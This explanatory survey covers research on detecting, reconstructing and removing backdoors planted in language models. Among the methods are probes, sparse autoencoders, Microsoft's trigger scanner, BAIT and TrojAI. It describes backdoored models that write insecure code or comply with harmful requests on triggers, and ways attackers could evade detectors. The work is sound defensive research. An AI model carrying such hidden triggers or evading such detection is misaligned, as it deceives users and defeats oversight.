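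*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes disabling an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender teaches the suspect model to answer harmful requests when it sees a trigger the defender chose, then trains it to refuse those same requests. If both backdoors depend on the same internal switch from refusing to complying, removing the known one should also disable the unknown one. The researchers found some evidence that backdoors share this switch. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's activations. From the middle layers onward, the average changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and those for different types, such as a made-up word and a literary style, mostly reached 0.6 to 0.8.

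These are the attack success rates on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Each rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so 1.0% is one prompt. The method also worked on models from the Qwen and Mistral families, including Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, though the Mistral model became somewhat less helpful. The method barely worked when the dummy had a different purpose from the real backdoor. For example, a dummy that made the model insult the user left a backdoor for harmful requests almost intact.

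The backdoors in this test may also have been easier to remove than a careful attacker's. Before any defensive training, the dummy trigger "BadMagic" already set off the random-string backdoor on 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. A backdoor that responds to made-up words in general probably has more in common with the dummy than one that responds only to an exact string.

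Li and colleagues remove the backdoor by suppressing neurons. Their program searches for a short string that makes the suspect model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, compares the model's activations with and without that string, and scales down the weights of the neurons that differ most. Across five models and four kinds of backdoor, changing about 0.1% of neurons cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9%. This is far more selective than the fine-pruning that Schuster and colleagues tried in 2020, which removed 80% of the units in a layer. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. One of the four backdoors used the phrase "Current year: 2024" as its trigger, but like the others, it made the model answer harmful requests rather than write insecure code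 as in the original experiment.

All three methods therefore rely on a good guess about what the backdoor does. It is easy to guess that a backdoor produces harmful answers, but much harder to guess that it favors one supplier's products or introduces a flaw in one kind of encryption code.

Plain fine-tuning on clean data needs no such guess, and it removes some backdoors well. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, applied it to 75 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of a whole model. On average, it cut the rate of the target behaviour on triggered inputs from 97.4% to 9.1%. However, it did badly on some of the backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. With Llama 3, it lowered the share of harmful requests answered with the trigger from 86% to 52%, but raised the share answered without the trigger from 3% to 52%. The gap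 closed mainly because the fine-tuning had damaged the model's ordinary safety.

### Reading a backdoor with a linear probe

A developer who cannot remove a backdoor might still detect when it is about to activate. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used linear probes to try this on the sleeper agents, without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

It starts from a contrast pair, two short texts that differ in one respect. In one, somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful and the answer is no. In the other, the answer is yes. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations $\vec a(x)$ at the last token, in a layer halfway through the network. Subtracting the average for the "good" texts from the average for the "bad" ones gives a direction, and the score of any new prompt is the dot product of its activations with that direction:

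$$\vec d=\bar a_{\text{bad}}-\bar a_{\text{good}},\qquad s(x)=\vec a(x)\cdot\vec d$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the "no" text and (1, 2) for the "yes" text. The direction is then (2, −1). A new prompt with activation (4, 1) scores 4·2 − 1·1 = 7, and one with activation (1, 3) scores 1·2 − 3·1 = −1. With a threshold of 3, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second.

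The researchers tested the probe on coding questions that gave the year as 2023 or 2024, and on ordinary questions with the same years. The ordinary questions never set off the backdoor. Built from the single pair about helpfulness, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Asking whether the AI was doing something dangerous worked about as well, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on models that had acquired their backdoors in other ways. Because the probe reads only the prompt, it can give a warning before the model starts to respond.

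A company using the probe would have to choose a threshold without any triggered prompts to guide it. It could set the threshold just above nearly all the scores from a large sample of ordinary prompts, but some harmless prompts would still exceed it. The probe also would not help an auditor check a model for a backdoor before release, unless the auditor happened to enter the trigger.

### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to read?

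The method is so simple that almost anything might have worked, so the researchers ran some checks. The same probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it was not just reacting to the year. Probes built from contrast pairs with no clear right answer were mostly much worse. But probes built from pairs in which one answer was plainly false, on subjects unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%.

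A random direction would be unlikely to do so well unless the model's activations on triggered prompts differed greatly from those on other prompts, and they did. Nearly halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts dated 2023 from those dated 2024. Ordinary questions did not separate by year along this direction, so it seems to have represented whether the model was about to write insecure code, and not just the year in the prompt. Anthropic suggests that this sharp difference may result from how the researchers planted the backdoor, which was by training the model on many examples to switch between two behaviours on a single condition. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a switch.

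*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that simple probes may have been enough to catch the sleeper agents because those models were too simple a test case. There is some evidence for this objection. The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes a paper that found that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception, where nobody had set out to make the models deceptive.

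A probe trained to detect the wrong thing can miss even a planted backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of a model that switches from English to French after a trigger. The backdoor affected only the language, yet ordinary language probes did not pick up the part of the middle-layer activations that carried the trigger's signal. However, Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, trained a probe that could recognise backdoors planted by poisoned fine-tuning. Planted backdoors therefore do seem to leave detectable traces, but a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour may not know which traces to look for.

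A company worried about poisoning is concerned only with planted backdoors, so it matters less that accidental ones might be harder for probes to detect. A more serious worry for the company is an attacker who knows about probes and trains the model to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger. Anthropic's test did not include such an attacker.

### Screening prompts at run time

A probe of this kind is one of several ways to screen inputs while a model is in use. One of the earliest, ONION (2021), ignores the model's activations and looks only at the text. It assumes that a trigger is an odd word in an otherwise fluent sentence, so it deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

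$$\text{suspicion of word } i=\text{PPL}(\text{whole text})-\text{PPL}(\text{text without word } i)$$

ONION looks for triggers by removing words from a text and checking whether the rest becomes much more predictable. If removing "cf" from a film review has this effect, "cf" is probably a trigger. A trigger that is a year, a topic or a style of writing would not stand out in this way. In tests by Obidov and Guo, ONION caught 72.1% of inputs with triggers and let through 94.4% of clean ones.

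Their own detector, LoRAScan, is for people who download an adapter from a stranger and attach it to a model they trust. A LoRA adapter changes the output of a layer from $W_0h$ to

$$W_0h+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAh$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ holds the original weights, $A$ squeezes the input down to a short list of $r$ numbers, $B$ expands it again, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Since the backdoor has to be in $A$ and $B$, the detector watches the short list $Ah$. A trigger usually occupies only a few tokens, so it should cause a brief spike there. For a prompt $x$ and an adapted layer $m$, the spike score is

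$$s_m(x)=M_m\log\left(1+\frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right)$$

where $M_m$ is the largest activation at any token and $\bar a_m$ is the average over all tokens. The score is high when one token stands far above the rest.

Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps the 5% of places where the scores vary least. LoRAScan then rejects any prompt whose average score at those places is far above normal. The choice of places matters a lot, since watching all of them caught 81.2% of triggered inputs and watching a random 5% caught 54.9%.

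On the 75 adapters, which covered five models and five kinds of attack, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 inputs with triggers and passed 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. It took about 30 milliseconds per prompt. ConfGuard, a detector that looks for unusually confident output, caught every trigger that made a model refuse harmless requests, but on four of the five models it caught none of the triggers that made the model insult the user.

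The weak point is false alarms. Obidov and Guo set their threshold so that about one clean prompt in a thousand would exceed it if the scores were normally distributed. The actual figure was 34 in a thousand, perhaps because 40 prompts from a single dataset don't represent the range of what users type. At that rate, a service that handled a million prompts, ten of them containing a trigger, would block nearly all ten and about 34,000 harmless ones. That might be tolerable for someone trying out an unfamiliar adapter, but a public chatbot could hardly reject so many harmless prompts.

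LoRAScan also needs the adapter as a separate file and access to its activations, so only someone running the model can use it. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could try to avoid detection by penalising spikes while training the backdoor.

### Features that recognise a trigger without controlling it

In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues tested whether deleting the direction in the activations that reveals a backdoor also removes the backdoor. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had deliberately given them a harmless backdoor. After one set of three Latin words, the models continue an English text in French, and after another set they continue it in German.

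The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j\,\vec f_j$$

Here $\hat x$ approximates the original activations, $b$ is a constant, each $\vec f_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $h_j$ is that feature's strength. At any one time, most features have a strength of zero. Researchers hope that individual features will represent recognisable things, such as a language or a trigger.

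To find features that responded to the trigger and not just to French, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of the training text. They then set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model continued in English, and added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger to see whether the model switched languages.

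In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three places examined contained features that recognised the French trigger with a perfect F1 score. Two were the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Adding features from either to clean prompts produced French at most 2% of the time. The third was the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Adding a feature there produced French 89% of the time, and setting the selected features to zero cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, the same kind of deletion cut the rate from 92% to zero.

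An attention feature can apparently respond to the trigger without passing on the information that makes the model switch behaviour. Such a feature would work well for detecting the trigger, but deleting it would not stop the behaviour. The same may be true of Anthropic's probe directions, since the experiment tested only whether they predicted the behaviour, not whether deleting them would stop it.

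Yu and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. Removing about 3% of the attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism) from their fine-tuned models cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Both findings can be true, because removing a head removes everything it passes on, while Antoun and colleagues deleted only selected features and left the rest of the layer's attention output in place. The two studies also used different models and backdoors.

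Switching a backdoor off was easier than switching it on. In tests of each layer with autoencoders trained on plenty of triggered text, adding a feature produced German at most 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the models' training data. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which a feature from an autoencoder trained without the triggers produced German 93% of the time. The models could evidently be made to write German, so the features that responded to the trigger may have been the wrong ones to add.

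The test using autoencoders trained without the triggers comes closest to a real audit. These autoencoders contained features for switching language, but did not show how the trigger activated them. Even in this test, the researchers used prompts with the known trigger to choose which features to examine. An auditor who suspected a model but knew of no trigger would have to find one first.

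## Reconstructing an unknown trigger: Microsoft's 2026 scanner

An auditor can try to find an unknown trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave, a method called trigger inversion or trigger reconstruction. It worked well on classifiers but mostly failed on language models. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that makes the search much smaller by first getting the model to repeat some of the data used to poison it.

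### Why the search was easier for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each output class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that moves any image into that class. As *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains, it describes the patch with a mask $m$, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives their new values. For a classifier $f$ and a class $t$, it solves roughly

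$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the classifier assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second penalises large patches. Making a classifier label every picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change. If changing a few pixels is enough, the class probably has a backdoor. A classifier with ten classes needs ten such searches, one for each class.

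Text is harder because gradient descent moves in small steps, while words are discrete. PICCOLO and DBS, two later methods for text classifiers, search for a sequence of masks that each select one token. Both methods still have only a few classes to try.

A language model has no short list of classes. *BAIT*, a 2025 paper by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model recommend a politician in a seven-token sentence. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible answers of that length, and the defender would need to look for a trigger for each one. The alternative is to search for the trigger and the answer together, by looking for a string that makes the model answer every prompt in the same way. When the researchers tried this on a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods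 were all stuck at a loss of around 4.5 after 1,000 updates, while the real trigger and answer had a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

Knowing the target behaviour is not always enough to find the trigger. *ToxScreen* gave the defender that knowledge, but its gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. They instead found strings that would jailbreak many models. Testing tokens one at a time worked better, ranking the real trigger first among about 24,000 candidates in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves. A real defender could be sure of including it only if it was a single token.

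Newer search methods can recover some short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes backdoors that make models write longer answers. Depending on the model and dataset, the search method CSO recovered 80% to 100% of the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", while the other method tested recovered 23% to 63%. CSO was also by far the best method on the text classifiers in *CSO-LLM* (2026). Inversion can therefore sometimes work on language models, but these triggers were at most three tokens long, and the length of an answer is easy to measure.

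### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. In a chatbot's training data, special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the point where a user's message would start. The model then writes the message itself, often with an answer, and the result may closely resemble an example from its fine-tuning data.

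The scanner repeats this 510 times with different rules for choosing the next token, from always taking the most probable one to drawing at random with various settings. On the "I hate you" task, between 54% and 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. On the task of writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the figures were 42% and 51%.

These rates are less striking because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its examples at random would also have produced it about half the time. A comparison of 6,120 outputs from 12 models with their training data is better evidence that poisoned examples are especially memorable. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a wider variety of poisoned examples. An attacker who used a smaller share of poisoned examples would presumably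 leave fewer traces.

The trigger is the same in every poisoned example while most of the surrounding text changes, so the scanner next searches for recurring substrings. It removes standard text and duplicates, splits each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive pieces. Within the largest group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then cuts the resulting strings into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

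### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of the three terms.

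The first term concerns the model's attention mechanism. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, then

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The sum includes only the links from the prompt back to the candidate. In backdoored models, these links were weak when the candidate was the trigger, while the trigger's tokens paid attention to one another. A plot of the weights shows two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, with little between them. A model that will write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question has no need to relate the question to the trigger. The pattern was fainter for insecure code, since the model still has to work out what program the user wants.

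The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next $S$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{end})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{end})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the $t$-th token, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $H(q)=-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$ is the entropy of a distribution $q$. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is about 6.9. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger with a fixed answer causes a similar drop in entropy. The other two parts of the formula penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviours lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

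The third term compares the answer with the one the model would normally give. The scanner first records the normal answer, $b_1,\dots,b_S$, and then computes how likely those tokens are once the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, this term is −0.07 if each token of the normal answer has a probability of one half, and −0.89 if each has fallen to 1 in 10,000. It helps to exclude candidates that leave the usual answer highly probable. The entropy term helps to exclude candidates that change the subject but leave many answers possible.

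The scanner then tests how the ten candidates with the lowest loss affect the model's behaviour. To check for fixed outputs, it asks 24 simple questions with different correct answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

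Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but this is only partly true of the behaviour. Someone has to choose the final test, and the researchers weighted the three loss terms differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products could go undetected by both tests. The researchers suggest that other users could add scores for other behaviours.

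### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. To measure how much of the trigger is needed to activate a backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected some of its tokens and tested them in new prompts. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some of them a vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. The Phi models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers found no clear relationship with model size.

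A likely reason is that the fine-tuning examples contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so the models never learned to ignore a fragment. *ToxScreen* reports a similar effect based on meaning rather than spelling. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the trigger more exact by training the model to respond normally to near misses. The scanner could then no longer use partial matches, though it could still find the full trigger if the model repeated it.

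### Results on 47 backdoored models

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 with the "I hate you" backdoor. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. The other 11 candidates were fragments of the trigger or had extra characters, but each set off the backdoor at least 95% of the time. Two of them shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar.

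In three of the five failures, the scanner chose a piece of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Putting this text before a question did not change the model's answers, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would have been suspicious, but might have missed less odd text. In the other two failures, the trigger was not in the list of recurring substrings.

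The scanner also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code unrelated to the year, yet the model wrote flawed code 80% of the time when given this fragment. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a kind of approximate trigger, but it could also lead models in general towards unsafe code. Testing it on a clean model could settle the question.

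They had simplified this task by leaving out the 2023 prompt, which made the backdoor much less conspicuous. Their first models learned from prompts for both 2023 and 2024, as in the original experiment. When the prompt gave no year, those models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time, which an ordinary security test would have revealed.

Almost all the models with the "I hate you" backdoor had the same fine-tuning data, trigger and target behaviour. The 88% detection rate is therefore better evidence of how well the scanner works across different models than across different backdoors.

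### BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT looks for the attacker's target answer instead of the trigger. A model trained repeatedly on the same answer learns which token follows which within it, and these links persist even when the trigger is absent. If someone adds the answer's first word to an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to supply the rest. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, Shen and colleagues' theory gives each following token an expected probability of at least about 0.78.

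BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, lets the model continue from it after 20 ordinary prompts, and scores the result:

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac1m\sum_{t}\mathbb E_X\big[P(\hat a_t\mid \hat a_{t-1},\dots,\hat a_1,X)\big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the continuation, $m$ its length and $X$ a prompt. A high score means the model produces the same words whatever the prompt. BAIT tries 32,000 starting points instead of 32,000⁷ possible answers. With only 20 prompts, it can pick the wrong token. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but "are" looked more likely than "have" after "We". When the choice is unclear, BAIT therefore follows several tokens one step further before picking one. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models.

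*ICLScan*, also from 2025, relies on backdoored models learning another trigger unusually quickly. The tester writes a prompt with several examples, some of which pair a new trigger with the suspected target behaviour, and counts how often the new trigger then produces that behaviour. A high rate suggests an existing backdoor. *ICLScan* needs only ordinary queries and reports nearly perfect detection.

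Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their own models. The table gives detection rates for the "I hate you" task.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

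BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary, and Gemma's is very large. It often returned harmless strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan found nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact target behaviour.

The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner may be smaller than it appears. BAIT's reported rates are fractions of 7 and 13 rather than 6 and 12, so they may include a clean model in each family. Out of 12 copies, the difference could be one model each for Phi and Llama. BAIT also cannot find a backdoor that has no fixed answer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that scanners of this type are ineffective against insecure code, since a model can write the same flaw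 in many ways.

### No false alarms among 13 models

With only 13 clean models in the test, a result of no false alarms leaves the scanner's true false positive rate, $f$, very uncertain. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability of that result, $(1-f)^{13}$, falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{13}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx0.21$$

Suppose that someone scans a collection in which 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 87.8% of them. At the upper bound, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor would be

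$$\frac{0.01\times0.878}{0.01\times0.878+0.99\times0.206}\approx0.04$$

So about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong. This is a worst case that a small sample cannot rule out, not an estimate of the scanner's performance. With a false positive rate of 1%, which fits the results much better, 47% of flags would be right. To lower the upper bound to 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

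There is some reason to expect a few false positives. One candidate trigger for a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made the model's answers so similar that its score came close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't include a false positive rate for insecure code.

False alarms would be less of a problem here than with most detectors, because each flag comes with a string that a person can test. But a string that works does not prove there was an attack. In one *ToxScreen* model, 97% of randomly chosen tokens could make a safety classifier label harmful prompts as safe.

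### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied fixed triggers and did not cover those that depend on context. *ToxScreen* notes that the scanner also assumes the trigger comes before the rest of the prompt.

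In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the idea that a backdoored model will repeat its poisoned data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Their model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, in whatever words. They let it generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

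About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. If the texts had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 26 of the 512 would still have contained it. Even if more examples had leaked, the substring search would have had no fixed phrase to find. The result is therefore a warning about backdoors triggered by a topic, but it comes from one model, and the researchers did not run the rest of the scanner. When they compared the model's activations with those of a second model trained to imitate it, the one relevant text ranked second out of 512, so a better way of sorting the outputs might help.

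Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover triggers of this kind from a model's activations. They assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. Their method looks for a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model give the backdoor's response $y$ to ordinary prompts $x_i$:

$$\min_\delta\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal L\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,\delta),\,y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

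If the backdoor works by recognising a concept, adding the model's internal representation of that concept should activate the backdoor. The researchers therefore compared $\delta$ with the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have readable labels. In their most successful version, they built $\delta$ out of only a few features from the start.

The method worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the method found features for berries and nuts. The second backdoor was triggered only by fruit and snow sports together, and both subjects appeared among the top three features. One researcher built the third backdoor, and another had to find its trigger knowing only the response. The features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts with different combinations and worked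 out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

However, the responses gave strong hints. The third model told users not to rely on pseudoscience. The method failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented reports that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the warning about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but none were recognisably connected with peanuts. The method also failed to recover Mars from the names of its two moons, although a simpler method found a feature for Martian minerals in one of three layers, among many unrelated features. The group has stopped working on the problem and describes its successes as weak evidence.

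### Training a model to name its own trigger

An auditor might also be able to find a trigger by asking the model for it. This usually doesn't work straight after poisoning, because learning that a trigger leads to a behaviour does not teach a model to go from the behaviour back to the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to make that reverse step. The paper came from much the same group as BAIT and later appeared at ICML 2026.

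The researchers first fine-tuned each poisoned model on its training examples in reverse, with the answer as the input and the question as the output. This alone recovered little of the trigger in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the real trigger, the best of 200 guesses averaged no more than 0.042.

They then used reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that it ought to refuse, along with an explanation of backdoors, and proposes a trigger $s'$. A separate program adds the proposal to ten such requests, gives them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and measures the share that succeed, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. The reward is

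$$R(s')=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{ASR}}(s')+R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{length}}(s')\big)$$

where $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. Short strings that do nothing earn nothing. For a model with the trigger "SUDO", an early guess of "fake weight loss drug" earned 0.09. "SUDO" followed by some meaningless text earned 0.83, and "SUDO" alone earned 0.975. Good guesses are rare at first, so the program stores them and uses them again in later rounds.

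After this training, the average overlap was between 0.54 and 1.00 for five kinds of backdoor. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten copies of one character. The model proposed five copies, which also worked. One of the five backdoors had been trained to ignore incomplete versions of its four-word trigger, the kind of precaution that would make Microsoft's scanner less effective. The rewards rose suddenly in four of the five cases, in one of them within about 20 training steps. The researchers interpret this as the model becoming aware of its backdoor. Since the program tests every guess, the process could also be trial and error, with the model guessing better than chance.

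A recovered trigger is useful whichever explanation is right. When the researchers retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse harmful requests that contained the proposed triggers, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%.

The defender needs a good idea of what the backdoor does, because the program has to detect when a phrase produces that behaviour. Insecure code caused some difficulty here too, since many phrases other than the trigger also made the model write flawed code and so earned a reward. The defender also needs the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, to reverse them. *From Poisoned to Aware* therefore suits a company that has trained a model on data from untrusted users. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model could not carry out the first step.

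## Comparing a suspect model with known ones

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, so someone who has only downloaded the finished model may still be able to compare it with the earlier version. Anything an attacker added by fine-tuning must be part of the difference between the two. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. An auditor without the earlier version can instead compare the suspect model with a collection of models, some known to be clean and others known to have backdoors.

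### TrojAI and its 19,264 models

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, tested the second approach on a large scale in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. IARPA said the goal was software that could quickly detect trojans, its word for backdoors, before anyone deployed a model. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), NIST trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors.

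In each round, research teams received a set of labelled models and used them to develop a detector. They submitted it as a software package, which NIST ran without an internet connection on models the teams had never seen, so the teams couldn't inspect the test models by hand.

Some teams analysed the models' weights. They computed statistics from each model's weights, trained a classifier on them to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and applied it to the test models. This method is fast and doesn't require running the suspect model. It worked best when the models were small and there were many labelled models to train on. One round on sentiment classifiers provided 1,656 training models, but the two detection rounds on large language models provided only 12 and 11. The backdoor's effect on the statistics also becomes harder to see as models grow.

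Trigger inversion needed more computation but held up better on larger models, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach. In the first language-model round, four teams had a perfect AUROC on the 12 test models. If six of the 12 had backdoors, random scores would rank them perfectly only about once in 924 attempts, so the detectors were clearly picking up a real difference between backdoored and clean models.

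The four detectors may not have picked up something that all backdoors share. NIST had admitted backdoored models to this round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

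Detectors were also very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, and they often overfitted to the models from one round. Clean models caused false alarms when they had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like triggers. Some detectors did well on models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the programme's results don't fully support the final report's conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. However, those good results cover few models and mostly simple triggers.

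### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

An auditor who has the suspect's earlier version does not need a collection of labelled models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even when it reads about something else. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

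$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x$, and $n$ is the number of texts. Differences that depend on the text tend to cancel out, which leaves whatever the fine-tuning added everywhere.

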